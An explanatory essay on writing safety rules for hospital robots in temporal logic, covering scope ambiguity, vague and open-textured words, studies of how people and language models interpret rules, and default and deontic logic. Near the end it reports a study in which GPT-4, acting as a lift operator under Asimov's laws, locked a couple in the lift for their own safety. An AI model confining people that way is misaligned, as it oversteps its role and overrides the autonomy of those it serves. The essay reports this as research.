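An engineer who cannot reach the nurses might decide to adopt the stronger reading whenever there is a doubt, on the grounds that it satisfies both. Sometimes no possible system meets it. Add "always" to the first demand, giving "a nurse must always supervise every robot", and the two readings become four:

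- One nurse supervises all the robots, all the time: ∃n ∀r G sup(n, r)
- Each robot has its own nurse, who never changes: ∀r ∃n G sup(n, r)
- At each moment one nurse supervises all the robots, but she may hand over to another: G ∃n ∀r sup(n, r)
- At each moment each robot has some nurse: G ∀r ∃n sup(n, r)

The first reading entails the other three. The second and third each entail the fourth, but neither entails the other. If the robots run around the clock, the first two readings would require nurses who never sleep, so a hospital could carry out only the third and fourth. The third, which makes a single nurse responsible for the fleet on each shift, is stronger than the fourth, but it may still be a worse arrangement if the robots are on different floors.

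Choosing the stronger reading of a phrase can also produce a weaker rule. In "if all the exits are not free, the robot must sound its alarm", the condition may mean that no exit is free or that not every exit is free. The first reading is stronger because it entails the second when there is at least one exit. But it requires the alarm in fewer situations, so an engineer who chose it would get the weaker rule. The same reversal happens whenever an ambiguous phrase is in an "if" clause or after "not".

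In some pairs, neither reading is stronger, as with the two kinds of obligation or the same-step and next-step stops. The engineer could impose both stop rules only if the robot can halt in the same second that the nurse presses the button.

### Which scope people prefer

Psychologists have studied one type of scope ambiguity for decades, using sentences such as "every kid climbed a tree". In *Interpretation of Quantifier Scope Ambiguities* (Kurtzman and MacDonald, 1988), 24 students read such a sentence, then judged as fast as they could whether a second one, such as "the trees were full of apples" or "the tree was full of apples", was compatible with it. The table gives the percentage of pairs they judged compatible.

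| First sentence | Verb | Second sentence about one thing | Second sentence about several |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Every kid … a tree" | Action, such as "climbed" | 25.0 | 81.3 |
| "Every kid … a tree" | Perception, such as "saw" | 62.5 | 72.9 |
| "A kid … every tree" | Action | 87.5 | 14.5 |
| "A kid … every tree" | Perception | 85.4 | 14.5 |

The students mostly gave wide scope to whichever phrase came first, and few reported noticing any ambiguity. "A nurse must supervise every robot" has the word order of the last two rows, so these students would probably have taken it to mean that one nurse must supervise all the robots, without noticing another possible meaning.

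Word order is a poor general explanation of which reading people prefer. Kurtzman and Macdonald (1993), in *Resolution of Quantifier Scope Ambiguities*, tested three grammatical constructions and found that word order had little or no effect and that no single structural principle fitted the preferences. They proposed that readers may consider both readings at first, then keep the one that best satisfies several principles together. Feiman and Snedeker (2016), in *The logic in language*, treat the 1993 study as an exception because it found a slight preference for "a" over "every", while most studies found the reverse. They cite an argument that the study's measurement method produced that result.

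The choice among "each", "every" and "all" also affects a rule's meaning. When Feiman and Snedeker asked people to choose the picture that matched a sentence, the preferred reading varied a good deal with the quantifier. In 1975 Ioup described "each" as the most likely to take wide scope, followed by "every" and then "all". AnderBois, Brasoveanu and Henderson, in *The Pragmatics of Quantifier Scope*, illustrate this with "she knows a solution to every problem", which suggests many solutions, and "she knows a solution to all problems", which suggests one. A nurse who wants a supervisor for each robot would therefore do better to say "each".

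Knowledge of the world can override the wording. As AnderBois and colleagues note, "a doctor lives in every city" must be about many doctors, because nobody lives in every city. Preferences also vary between sentences with the same structure. In *Interpreting Quantifier Scope Ambiguity*, Dwivedi (2013) reports that people chose the reading with several objects about 74 per cent of the time overall. The rate was close to 100 per cent for "every kid climbed a tree" and close to 50 per cent for "every jeweller appraised a diamond". People have less experience to guide them when a technology is new. Until a hospital has decided whether supervision means walking beside a robot or watching a screen, its staff can't use common sense to rule out the reading with a single nurse.

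Dwivedi argues that readers may leave the scope of a sentence like "a nurse must supervise every robot" unresolved until a task makes them work it out. If so, some nurses who say it may not have decided between the readings, and a question would make them decide rather than recall what they meant. Careful readers also disagree about scope. According to AnderBois and colleagues, Higgins and Sadock had annotators mark the scope in 893 newspaper sentences that each contained two quantifiers, and the annotators agreed on only 76.3 per cent of them.

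These experiments used descriptions of events, and none of the sentences quoted above contains "must". In everyday reading, little depends on the answer, so the percentages are at best a rough guide to how people read safety demands.

### Mistakes in writing the formula

A person who has settled on a reading can still write the wrong formula for it. Greenman, Saarinen and colleagues (2022) began the study in *Little Tricky Logic* after a roboticist made a mistake while introducing LTL at a research talk and no one in the audience corrected it. Over two years they tested students on an applied logic course and 29 researchers who had encountered LTL before, most of whom worked on formal methods. When translating English into LTL, the students got 47 per cent of their answers wrong in each of the two later rounds, and the researchers got 28 per cent wrong. Both groups did better when translating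 LTL into English, with the students getting 23 and 24 per cent wrong in those rounds and the researchers 15 per cent.

The most common error in writing formulas was to leave out "always". An LTL formula without G at the front applies only to the first state of the trace. If an engineer writes ¬contact(p) where she means G ¬contact(p), the verifier will approve any robot that isn't touching anyone when it starts. Engineers can also leave out a G in the middle of a formula. "Once the fire alarm has sounded, the robot must stay still" should become G (alarm → G ¬moving). Without the second G, the robot may drive away as soon as the alarm stops.

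Other errors involved "until" and "eventually". Half of the students in one round misread at least one "until" formula as allowing its second part never to come true. Under that reading, the rule "locked U at_ward" would allow a robot never to reach the ward. In four answers, researchers used "eventually" as if it meant the first time something happens. To express "the red light is on in exactly one state", one researcher wrote a formula that requires some red state after which the light stays off for good. A light that flashes all day and then stays off also satisfies that formula.

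Greenman and colleagues also set aside answers that were correct under a reasonable reading they had not intended. They meant "Blue will turn on" to cover a light that was already on, but some students took it to mean that the light had to switch from off to on. In one round they counted 18 such answers, although each question was supposed to have a single correct translation.

The participants had no solver and no real system to work on, and the students all came from one university. Engineers with tools would catch some of these errors, but a tool cannot catch a formula that is wrong in the same way as the system it describes.

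Operators for "must" and "may" are another source of mistakes. *Finding Common Mistakes In Modelling With Mathematical Formalisms Using LLMs* (2026) analyses 12,482 pairs of formulas from exercises in modal logic, which has one operator for what is necessary and another for what is possible. Two recurring mistakes that changed or added one of these operators accounted for 2.1 and 1.4 per cent of the pairs.

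### Scope in language models

Early tests found that language models tend to settle on one reading, much as people do. In *Zero and Few-shot Semantic Parsing with Ambiguous Inputs* (2023), models that could write the formula for one reading of an ambiguous sentence mostly did not write the other. Their overall preferences about scope matched people's. Kamath and colleagues (2024) gave models an "every … a" sentence with two statements that spelled out its readings.

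Fang, Li and Cong (2025), in *Quantifier Scope Interpretation in Language Learners and LLMs*, point out a problem with testing only "every … a" sentences, which is that one reading entails the other. If three children all climb the same tree, then each child has climbed some tree, so "every child climbed a tree" is true on both readings. A person or model that accepts the sentence for that story might have either reading in mind. Fang, Li and Cong therefore also tested "a child climbed every tree". If a different child climbs each tree, this sentence is true on its less obvious reading and false on the other.

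They placed each sentence after a story that favoured one reading, then after a story that favoured the other, and compared the probabilities that seven small models from 2018 to 2023 gave it. The models generally gave "every child climbed a tree" a higher probability after the story in which each child climbed a different tree, which is also how most people read it. They mostly gave "a child climbed every tree" a higher probability after the story with several children, whereas people strongly prefer the reading with one child. The nurses' sentence has this second form, so a small model could easily interpret it differently from a nurse. In a brief further test, DeepSeek-R1, a much larger model from 2025, favoured the reading that follows word order in over 73 per cent of the English cases, which suggests that stronger models may be closer to people.

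Choosing between two stories is easier than writing a formula. *Bridging Natural Language and Formal Specification* (2025) describes two mistakes that GPT-4o, a model released in 2024, made when writing formulas for real requirements. One formula required an output the instant a system entered a certain mode, although the requirement did not. In the other case, the model treated "unless" as "if not" when it meant "until something happens". For the rule "the robot stays on its charger unless a nurse calls it", that mistake would require the robot to be back on its charger the moment the call ended, before it had delivered anything.

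Small models that run on a hospital's own computers would keep its data private, but they make more mistakes. Andresel and colleagues tested four. Without any of their tool's aids, the largest, with 14 billion parameters, wrote grammatical LTL for 95.7 per cent of 70 requirements and gave the expected meaning for 68.5 per cent.

*Automatic Translation of Unstructured Requirements into Linear Temporal Logic* (2026) classifies 137 errors in language models' failed translations, some of which contained several errors. Only two were syntax errors. In 18 cases a temporal operator such as "always" was missing, and in 32 the formula left out part of the requirement. Another 23 errors produced a formula that could be true even when the system violated the requirement.

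## Vague words and cases nobody foresaw

An engineer who has settled the scope of every "not" and "always" in a demand may still not know where its ordinary words stop applying. In "don't let the robot get too close to visitors", "too close" is vague, while "visitors" seems clear but may become doubtful when something nobody had in mind arrives on the ward. Setting a minimum distance makes "too close" precise, though this has drawbacks. Philosophers and lawyers have long disagreed about how to resolve doubts about words like "visitors", where choosing a number doesn't help.

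### Where "too close" ends

Suppose the robot passes five centimetres from a visitor, which everyone agrees is too close. One extra millimetre surely can't make the distance acceptable, so 5.1 centimetres is also too close, and so is 5.2. After 9,950 such steps, we reach the absurd conclusion that ten metres is too close, even though the starting point is true and every step looks harmless. Philosophers call this a sorites argument, from the Greek for "heap", because the classic version takes a heap of sand apart one grain at a time.

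Philosophers disagree about what goes wrong. Some think there is an exact limit that nobody can know. Others think truth comes in degrees and decreases slightly at each step. An engineer doesn't have to settle this, because any formula with a number in it makes one of the steps false. Under ∀p G (dist(p) > 1), a distance of 1.000 metres is too close and 1.001 metres is not. The nurses never said that, and most of them would probably find it odd.

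In return, a nurse, the robot's manufacturer and an accident investigator can all get the same answer with a tape measure, and a verifier has something to check. *An experimental guide to vehicles in the park* (Struchiner, Hannikainen and de Almeida, 2020) draws on Frederick Schauer to summarise a similar case that legal philosophers have made for applying rules by their text. Following the text takes less time and effort than working out the best outcome each time. It can also lead to fewer mistakes overall, because people who try to weigh everything up often get it wrong.

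However, a threshold separates cases that hardly differ and groups together cases that differ a lot. A robot that passes a frail patient at 1.01 metres complies, while one that passes an alert porter at 0.99 metres does not. An engineer can soften this by letting the speed limit rise with distance, for example speed ≤ 0.3 × dist(p), though someone still has to choose the 0.3. The robot can then move at up to 0.15 metres per second at half a metre and 0.6 at two metres, and there is no boundary at one metre for a good planner to exploit.

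### Grading a violation

Signal temporal logic, a version of temporal logic for quantities such as distance and speed, can give each trace a robustness value as well as a pass or fail result. The value measures how far the trace is from the boundary between satisfying the formula and violating it. For the rule dist(p) > 1 at a single moment, it is dist(p) − 1. "Always" takes the lowest value in the trace, and "eventually" takes the highest. If the rule must always hold, a robot whose closest approach to a visitor is 1.4 metres scores 0.4, while closest approaches of 0.98 and 0.2 metres score −0.02 and −0.8. A negative score means a violation, and its size lets an engineer tell a slight breach from a serious one. A planner can also use the score to look for routes with a wide margin.

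The threshold is still in the formula, though. If the engineer changes it to 1.5 metres, the three scores become −0.1, −0.52 and −1.3. The ranking of the routes stays the same, but the route that used to comply now breaks the rule.

Grading also involves choices. Since "always" counts only the worst moment, a robot that comes within 0.98 metres of a visitor for one second scores the same as one that follows her at that distance down the whole corridor. Rules that combine two quantities are even harder to grade, such as the rule that the robot must not exceed 0.3 metres per second within one metre of a person. With one person nearby, the score at each moment is the larger of dist(p) − 1 and 0.3 − speed. A robot that passes at 1.5 metres per second and a distance of 0.95 metres scores −0.05. So does a robot that passes at 0.35 metres per second and a distance of 0.2 metres, although the first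 score is in metres and the second is in metres per second. To rescale them, the engineer must decide what difference in distance should count the same as a given difference in speed.

### Words that no definition closes

Suppose the ward's rule is "the robot must give way to visitors", and everybody agrees on who counts as a visitor. Then a patient's daughter who lives abroad starts to visit him through a wheeled screen that shows her face and that she steers along the corridor. Must the robot give way to the screen? Measuring the screen won't settle this, and neither will the way people have used the word "visitor", because they learned it when every visitor came in person.

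The philosopher Friedrich Waismann named this feature of words "open texture" in 1945. *Open Texture and Analyticity* (Shapiro and Roberts, 2019) explains that a word has open texture if there could be an object for which neither the word's established use nor the facts determine whether the word applies. Waismann's examples were a cat that grows to a gigantic size or comes back from the dead, and a metal that passes every test for gold but emits a new kind of radiation. He argued that we limit a concept in the directions we have had reason to consider and tend to overlook the others. He distinguished open texture from vagueness on the grounds that more accurate rules can remedy vagueness but not open texture.

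Shapiro and Roberts also quote a less fanciful example from Simon Blackburn's dictionary of philosophy. "Mother" was a clear word until medicine made it possible for one woman to produce the egg, another to carry the child and a third to bring it up. They point out that people who use such a word often rely on a presupposition, and that doubt appears when it fails. People can then decide the new case one way or the other, let the word take on two senses, or coin terms such as "biological mother". Each of these works but may leave further cases open.

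### Vehicles in the park

Lawyers have argued for decades over whether anyone can apply a rule without asking what it is for. The standard example comes from a 1958 exchange between two legal philosophers, H. L. A. Hart and Lon Fuller, about a rule that bans vehicles from a park. Hart held that such a rule has a core of settled meaning, where the text is enough to decide a case, such as that of an ordinary car. Around the core, he argued, is a penumbra of doubtful cases, such as bicycles, roller skates and toy cars.

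Fuller replied with the example of a Second World War truck, in perfect working order, that local patriots want to mount on a pedestal in the park as a memorial. The truck is clearly a vehicle, but Fuller thought the rule obviously allowed it. If the rule exists to keep people in the park safe, a memorial doesn't threaten that purpose the way a moving car does. He thought we rely on the purpose even when we ban an ordinary car, and fail to notice only because the case is so easy.

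Hart's side has a good answer to the truck example. Someone can consistently say that the memorial breaks the rule and that nobody should be punished for it, because what a rule covers is a separate question from what people should do about it. Schauer also reads Fuller as claiming that nobody can ever tell whether a rule applies without knowing its purpose. A single rule that people can apply from its words alone would refute that claim. Following a rule's text also has a practical advantage in a divided society, where people who disagree about what is good can often still agree on a wording and plan their lives around it.

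A verifier can work only the way Hart thought possible in core cases. If a formula bans delivery robots from the children's ward, it also bans a retired one that the staff have painted as a giraffe and bolted to a plinth there. To get Fuller's answer, the engineer would have to write the purpose into the formula, and "so that the children are safe" is at least as hard to formalize as "don't endanger anyone".

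### How people apply such rules

Struchiner and colleagues treated the dispute as partly a question about how people think, and tested it in four studies with volunteers recruited mainly through social media. In one, 272 people read that a restaurant owner had banned dogs after one bothered customers, to prevent similar trouble. Each person then judged four of eight cases. They also rated, from 1 to 7, whether the thing in each case was a dog and whether it bothered customers. The table shows seven of the cases.

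| Case | Said the rule was broken | "Was it a dog?" | "Did it bother customers?" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Misbehaving dog | 96% | 6.3 | 4.9 |
| Quiet dog | 90% | 6.1 | 2.6 |
| Guide dog | 48% | 6.5 | 2.5 |
| Taxidermied dog | 44% | 5.0 | 3.1 |
| Robot dog | 27% | 2.3 | 4.6 |
| Cat | 23% | 1.7 | 3.8 |
| Goldfish | 7% | 1.4 | 2.2 |

Most participants thought the quiet dog broke the rule and the annoying robot dog did not, which suggests that the rule's text mattered more than its purpose. But they split almost evenly on whether the guide dog broke the rule, even though they were surer that it was a dog than they were about any other case.

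Another study, with 200 people, used four rules and varied whether an action went against a rule's text, its purpose, both or neither. The estimated probability that someone would call the action a violation was 93 per cent if it went against both, 62 per cent for only the text, 22 per cent for only the purpose, and 4 per cent for neither. Text mattered more than purpose, which favours Hart. The one exception was the rule about vehicles in the park. The action meant to break only its text involved a toy car, and most people didn't think a toy car was a car.

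The remaining two studies fit Fuller's view better. In the first, 175 people each answered only one kind of question about 24 borderline cases, such as a driver who dictates a text message under a law against texting at the wheel. A case's average rating for breaking the rule correlated about as strongly with other people's ratings of moral blame (0.61) as with their ratings of whether the text had been violated (0.55). The last study returned to clear cases and varied the questions put to 364 people. When people weren't asked about blame, they gave almost equal rule-breaking ratings to violations of the text alone (3.46 out of 7) and of the purpose alone (3.54). When they also had to say whether the person was morally to blame, the ratings were 4.58 for the text and 3.45 for the purpose. Struchiner and colleagues suggest that people who can express their moral view separately then treat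 "was the rule broken?" as a narrower question.

The samples were not representative, and Struchiner and colleagues did not check that their violations of text and purpose were equally serious, so the exact sizes of these effects mean little. The effect of the extra question matters more to anyone who collects nurses' verdicts on what a robot did, because the same nurse might judge by the rule's purpose if asked only whether the robot broke the rule, but by its text if also asked whether anyone did wrong.

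Looking the word up is not a reliable alternative. In *Testing Ordinary Meaning*, Tobia (2020) tested dictionaries and large databases of published text, the two tools that American judges increasingly use to find a word's ordinary meaning. He compared how people apply a word such as "vehicle" with the verdicts reached by using a dictionary definition or data on common usage. Neither tool reliably matched people's judgements. An early version of the study, from 2018, included 999 ordinary people, 230 law students and 98 American judges, and found much the same pattern at every level of legal expertise.

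Dictionary definitions also tend to be too broad, while usage data tend to suggest meanings that are too narrow. A 1961 dictionary defined a vehicle as a means of carrying or transporting something, which would include roller skates and zip lines. Usage data suggest cars, because people mostly write "vehicle" when they mean a car, and aeroplanes don't appear among the associated words. Tobia calls it a fallacy to conclude from this that the word doesn't cover aeroplanes. An engineer who defines "visitor" from a month of corridor recordings could make the same mistake about the daughter's screen.

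### Can a specification be complete in advance?

Waismann's idea suggests a general argument that nobody can write a complete specification in advance. Step by step, it runs as follows:

1. A specification uses words or variables that stand for things in the world.
2. People set limits to such words only in the directions that they have thought of.
3. Nobody can think of every situation that might arise.
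4. So there is some possible situation in which it is unsettled whether a word in the specification applies.
5. If the verdict depends on that word, the specification gives no settled verdict.

Margalit writes in *Open Texture* that no set of rules can determine how such words apply in all possible situations, because we cannot foresee them all.

A formula about a finite world model seems to escape the argument. Suppose a model has 40 positions in the corridor, four speeds, and yes-or-no variables for "visitor ahead" and "touching someone". That makes 40 × 4 × 2 × 2 = 640 states, and a formula in these terms accepts or rejects every possible sequence of states. No unforeseen case can turn up inside the model, because the model's terms cannot describe one. Waismann himself thought that mathematical concepts were closed in this way. Shapiro (2025) thinks this is not quite right in general,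 but there is little room for doubt when all the states can be listed.

The daughter's screen will still come down the corridor. The robot's software will set "visitor ahead" to yes or no, and the formula will return a verdict as usual. The specification covers all 640 states, but the nurses' rule was about the corridor. Nobody ever decided which state the screen belongs in, and the model hides that open question without answering it.

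The argument is also weaker than it may sound, because it shows only that a doubtful case is possible, not that one is likely. A hospital needn't plan for a cat that comes back from the dead. A robot in a locked storeroom may never meet anything its engineers didn't foresee, while one in a public corridor probably will.

Some words are also more open than others. Shapiro and Roberts report that many philosophers think science fixes what counts as gold, even in cases nobody foresaw, because gold is the element with a certain atomic number. Science doesn't fix what counts as a visitor in this way, or what falls under words for artefacts, such as "car" or "table". A rule in metres and seconds therefore leaves less open than a rule about visitors, but it may be further from what the nurses care about.

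Step 4 is open to a further objection. *Wittgenstein and Waismann's open texture* criticises Waismann for not properly separating questions of meaning from questions of knowledge. Nobody foresaw the wheeled screen, but that is a fact about what people knew. There may still have been a correct answer all along to whether the word "visitor" applied to it. The objection is reasonable, but it doesn't help the engineer much, because someone still has to work out the answer for the robot.

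Economists and lawyers face the same difficulty with contracts. A complete contract would specify what each party must do in every possible situation. *Societal Alignment Frameworks Can Improve LLM Alignment* (2025) applies this idea to language models and concludes that a complete contract for an AI system is infeasible, partly because nobody can consider every possible outcome.

Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield (2018), in *Incomplete Contracting and AI Alignment*, argue that human contracts are also usually, and perhaps necessarily, incomplete, but that an external structure supports them. A hospital porter's contract doesn't cover wheeled screens. If he meets one, he can draw on ordinary manners and on what he knows his employer would want, and a court could settle any dispute that followed. The robot has only its formula, so Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield propose research on building AI that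 can connect an incomplete contract with this external structure, as people do.

### What to do when a case doesn't fit

The simplest policy is to forbid whatever the robot does not recognise, for example with G (unrecognised → ¬moving). A verifier can check this rule, and nobody has to foresee what the unrecognised thing will be. But stopping can itself be dangerous, as when the robot halts across a corridor in front of a running porter. A ward full of unusual equipment might also stop the robot. The rule's worst weakness is that it works only if the software detects that something is unfamiliar. If the software confidently classifies the daughter's screen as a trolley, the robot will drive on.

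A hospital can instead refer unclear cases to a named person, such as the nurse in charge of the shift. The formula might be G (unclear → (¬moving U ruling)), so that the robot stands still until she decides. Since "until" requires the ruling to come eventually, a trace in which she never answers violates the formula even though the robot did nothing wrong. The engineer has to decide who is then at fault. Referral lets a person consider the rule's purpose when its wording doesn't settle the case. It also takes time, and two nurses may disagree, as the participants did about the guide dog. Courts in common-law countries limit such disagreement by following earlier rulings, and a ward could do something similar by keeping a log of the nurses' rulings.

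Scheduled revision fits Waismann's view that definitions of such words are always open to correction. The engineers might review the odd cases every three months, add a variable for remote visitors and repeat the proof. American agencies do something similar when they turn a broad statute into detailed regulations. The review can turn a one-off ruling into a rule that everyone can read, but it comes too late for the first remote visitor, so the engineers also need a policy for cases that arise between reviews.

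### Leaving the rule in ordinary language

The hospital's remaining option is to skip the formula, keep "give way to visitors" as a sentence, and have a language model apply it to each case. The model may well have information about remote visits, and it can take the rule's purpose into account, as Fuller wanted. But nobody can be sure which reading it will apply.

In *Statutory Construction and Interpretation for Artificial Intelligence*, for example, He, Nadeem and colleagues (2025) told GPT-4, a model from 2023, that it was operating a lift under Isaac Asimov's laws of robotics. The first law forbids a robot to injure a human being or to allow one to come to harm through inaction. A couple who seemed unaware of a deadly epidemic and a lockdown asked to go to the lobby, and GPT-4 decided to lock them in the lift for their own safety. When the researchers told it that some time had passed,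 it eventually let them out, on the grounds that keeping them there might now do more harm than good.

Two studies from 2025 measured how far models diverge when they apply the same written rule. In *Stress-Testing Model Specs Reveals Character Differences among Language Models*, Zhang, Sleight and colleagues (2025) generated over 300,000 requests that force a choice between two values and collected responses from twelve leading models. The models diverged substantially on more than 70,000 of the requests.

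Zhang and colleagues also asked three models to judge whether 5,000 responses by OpenAI's models complied with OpenAI's published rules. Claude 4 Sonnet found fault with 48.1 per cent of the responses, Gemini 2.5 Pro with 36.5 per cent and o3 with 35.5 per cent. On average, any two judges agreed about 72 per cent of the time, but they would have agreed 52 per cent of the time if each had found fault with about 40 per cent of responses at random. Their agreement was therefore only about 20 percentage points above chance, out of a possible 48. This gives the reported score of 0.42 on a standard scale from 0 for chance to 1 for full agreement.

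Most of the disagreements examined came from different interpretations rather than carelessness. In one case, a parent wanted a home-school science curriculum without evolution or climate change. The judge o3 accepted the response because it contained no false statements, while Claude 4 Sonnet judged that omitting established theories violated the factual accuracy requirement. No judge was consistently the strictest. The requests were designed to be difficult, so disagreement is probably rarer in everyday use. Developers have since replaced all three models with newer ones.

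He and colleagues used ordinary conversations instead. Five smaller open models judged responses against 56 rules adapted from Anthropic's constitution for its Claude models. For 20 of the rules, the five models were not unanimous in more than half of the conversations. They disagreed in over 85 per cent of conversations on the rule that a response must "indicate a desire solely for humanity's benefit". Unanimity is a demanding standard, however. If each of five judges independently departed from the usual verdict one time in ten, they would disagree in 41 per cent of conversations.

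He and colleagues tried two remedies borrowed from law. One was to tell all five models how to interpret a rule, for example narrowly by its text or broadly by its purpose, the choice Hart and Fuller disputed. They tested this on the five most contentious rules. Without such an instruction, disagreement was at or near its highest, and the models mostly leaned towards broad readings.

The other remedy was to have a language model rewrite the rule until twelve differently instructed copies of a judge model agreed about it. He and colleagues measured disagreement by entropy, which is 0 when all twelve agree, about 0.41 when one dissents, and 1 when they split six to six. Average entropy for five rules ranged from 0.27 to 0.41 before rewriting and fell below 0.1 afterward.

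The new wording can change what the rule requires, though. "Your response must discourage and oppose torture" became "your response must not promote or condone torture", with similar changes for slavery and cruelty. A cake recipe clearly satisfies the second version, but it is hard to say whether it satisfies the first. The rewrite removed that doubt by dropping the duty to speak out against torture. Most of the seven people who compared the versions saw no substantial shift in meaning, but the same kind of change would matter on a hospital ward, where a robot told to "protect patients from falls" must do more than one told "don't knock patients over". He and colleagues acknowledge that verdicts can be consistent without matching what the rule's author intended.

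Disagreement between models could still be useful to a hospital that prefers formulas. Zhang and colleagues suggest treating it as a sign that a rule needs a clearer definition or another example. A hospital could run several models on each odd case and call the nurse in charge when their verdicts differ. This would catch some cases where the software is overconfident, but not those where all the models make the same mistake, as the engineers did with the water pumps.

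## Exceptions that people leave unsaid

Nobody on the ward has decided whether a patient's daughter who appears on a wheeled screen counts as a visitor. In other cases, people know how they would treat a situation but haven't mentioned it. A nurse who tells the engineer "never touch a patient" would still want the robot to pull a patient out of a burning room, and might be surprised to be asked. Philosophers call such a rule defeasible, meaning that it holds by default but has exceptions, not all of which are listed.

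An unstated exception differs from an unforeseen case such as the screen, which the nurse still has to decide because of open texture. It also differs from a change of mind. Suppose the nurse did mean to ban the robot from steadying patients on their feet, because she distrusted its grip, but dropped the ban after watching it work for six months. The engineer's formula was right until she dropped the ban, whereas a formula that forbade touching anyone in a fire was wrong from the start.

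The difference matters to anyone reviewing the robot's log. A robot that steadied a patient in March broke the rule in force at the time, but one that pulled her out of a fire did not. The nurse's answer may not reveal which kind of case it is, because she could say "of course it may" in either. The engineer can ask the nurse whether she would have answered the same way on the day she made the rule, though she may misremember.

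### Why ordinary logic needs a new rule for each exception

In ordinary logic, adding statements to a set never invalidates a conclusion that already follows from it. Logicians call this monotonicity. It suits mathematics, but it means that an extra sentence cannot make an exception to a rule.

Let fire(p) mean that person p is in a burning room. The rule ∀p G ¬contact(p) implies that the robot never touches a patient called Mrs Osei, even after the engineer adds that her room is on fire. If the engineer also adds a duty to pull people out, ∀p G (fire(p) → F contact(p)), no trace in which somebody is in a burning room satisfies both formulas. A verifier will then reject every robot if the world model includes such fires, and will miss the conflict if the model leaves them out.

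The engineer has to rewrite the original rule as ∀p G (contact(p) → fire(p)), which allows contact only in a fire. If the nurse later mentions that the robot should also catch people who fall, the engineer has to change the rule again, to ∀p G (contact(p) → (fire(p) ∨ falling(p))), where ∨ means "or".

Writing each exception as a separate rule causes a less obvious problem. Suppose one nurse says "hands off patients unless there's a fire" and another says "hands off patients unless they're falling". If an engineer imposes both rules, the robot may touch a patient only when there is a fire and she is falling, because each rule forbids the contact that the other allows. *Fuzzy Representation of Norms* (2026) describes this difference between one rule with two exceptions and two rules with one exception each, and recommends replacing "unless" with an explicit if–then–else.

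### Conclusions that a new fact can withdraw

The logician Raymond Reiter published default logic in 1980 as a way to draw conclusions that later facts can overturn. It adds rules called defaults to ordinary logic. A default is written A : B / C and means that if you have established A, and nothing you have established contradicts B, you may conclude C.

Let off(p) mean that the robot must keep its hands off p. The nurse's rule becomes the default

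patient(p) : off(p) / off(p)

and the engineer records the exception as an ordinary statement, fire(p) → ¬off(p).

If the robot knows only that Mrs Osei is a patient, nothing contradicts off(Osei), so it concludes that it must not touch her. If it also knows that she is in a burning room, the ordinary statement implies ¬off(Osei), which contradicts the middle part of the default. The default then no longer applies, and the robot may touch her. Adding a fact has removed a conclusion, which cannot happen in ordinary logic. The engineer can add the exception for falls as another line, falling(p) → ¬off(p), without editing the default.

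Default logic makes exceptions easy to add, but somebody still has to think of them. It also applies the usual rule when information about an exception is missing. A robot with a broken smoke detector has no evidence of a fire, so it will leave Mrs Osei where she is. The condition treated as normal therefore determines what the robot does when a sensor fails.

### When two defaults conflict

The engineer could instead write the rule about falls as a second default, falling(p) : catch(p) / catch(p), and state that the robot cannot catch someone without touching her. If Mrs Osei then stumbles, a robot that applies the hands-off default first concludes that it must not touch her, which blocks the default about falls. If it applies the default about falls first, it concludes that it must catch her, which blocks the hands-off default. Under Reiter's logic, either set of conclusions is acceptable,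 and neither takes priority.

One way to choose is to follow the more specific rule. "Help patients out of bed if their care plan requires it" covers only some patients, so it overrides "never touch a patient". But this works only if the broader rule covers every case the narrower one does. Visitors fall too, and most patients are not falling, so specificity doesn't settle what to do about Mrs Osei.

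The engineer can instead write down an order of priority, as Asimov did in his laws of robotics. His robots must obey orders unless they conflict with the law against harming people, and may protect themselves only if doing so conflicts with neither law. A fixed order is easy to check but can be wrong in particular cases. Townsend, Paterson and colleagues (2022), in *From Pluralistic Normative Principles to Autonomous-Agent Rules*, describe how to derive rules for care robots from broad principles such as privacy and autonomy. They leave the principles unranked because they think the importance of each depends on the situation. If a patient refuses her medicine, for example, respect for her autonomy may outweigh the good the medicine would do, but perhaps not if missing a dose would kill her.

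Ranking by severity accounts for such differences because it compares the harm that breaking each rule would cause in the case at hand. A broken hip is worse than an unwanted touch, so the robot should catch Mrs Osei, unless its metal arm would injure her more than the fall. However, the engineer then needs an estimate of each harm in the world model, which the nurses' demand did not include.

### "Do no harm" for software agents

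Weld and Etzioni (1994), in *The First Law of Robotics (a Call to Arms)*, tried to make Asimov's ranking usable for software agents, programs that carry out tasks for a user. They asked how to formalize "harm", how an agent can avoid it without too much computation, what to do when avoiding it conflicts with the agent's goals, and when to stop a human from harming herself. They argued that society would reject autonomous agents unless there was a credible way to make them safe.

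Their framework breaks "harm" down into conditions that an agent should protect. A "dont-disturb" constraint forbids the agent to make a condition false, even when its goals require it. A "restore" constraint requires the agent to put back what it has changed, unless that conflicts with its goals. In the hospital, "the exit is clear" might be a dont-disturb condition, and "the store-room door is shut" a restore condition. The robot would then abandon a delivery if it could only complete it by blocking the exit, but would complete a delivery even if it could not shut the door afterwards.

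This settles conflicts between a safety rule and a task, but not the nurse's exception. If the robot must not disturb the condition "nobody is touching the patient", it has to leave her in the fire. Asimov's first law forbids leaving her there, because it also covers harm that a robot allows through inaction. Weld and Etzioni showed how to extend their framework to only part of the question about people who endanger themselves.

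### Duties that arise after a breach

Some rules apply only once the robot has already done something wrong. The philosopher Roderick Chisholm showed in 1963 that such rules cause trouble for a logic of obligation. Here is a hospital version of his puzzle, in which O again stands for obligation, b means that the robot blocks the exit, and s means that it sounds its horn:

- The robot must not block the exit: O ¬b
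- It must be that, if the exit is clear, the horn is silent: O (¬b → ¬s)
- If the robot blocks the exit, it must sound its horn: b → O s
- The robot has broken down and is blocking the exit: b

The four sentences seem reasonable together, but they require the robot both to sound its horn and to keep it silent. The rules about the clear exit and the silent horn imply O ¬s, since the exit is clear and the horn is silent in every acceptable course of events. The last two sentences imply O s.

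Moving the "must" in the third sentence to give O (b → s) removes the contradiction, but the rules then give no guidance for when the exit is blocked. The exit is never blocked in an acceptable course of events, so any statement about what happens when it is blocked counts as true. O (b → ¬s) is therefore also true, and the rules don't favour warning people over staying silent.

A specification that only accepts or rejects traces has a similar defect. Every trace that satisfies G ¬b also satisfies G (b → s), because the exit is never blocked. Every trace in which the robot blocks the exit fails, whether or not it sounds its horn, so a verifier can't rate a robot that warns people above one that doesn't. For the second duty to affect the result, the engineer has to rank the failures, for example by treating a blocked exit with a warning as a less serious violation than one without.

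### Rules with "unless"

Townsend and colleagues designed a way to write rules for social, legal, ethical, empathetic and cultural (SLEEC) requirements so that they are easy to put into notation. Lawyers, ethicists, carers, users and engineers start with a simple rule, look for concerns about it, and add exceptions. They then check the longer rule for new concerns and stop when nobody raises any more.

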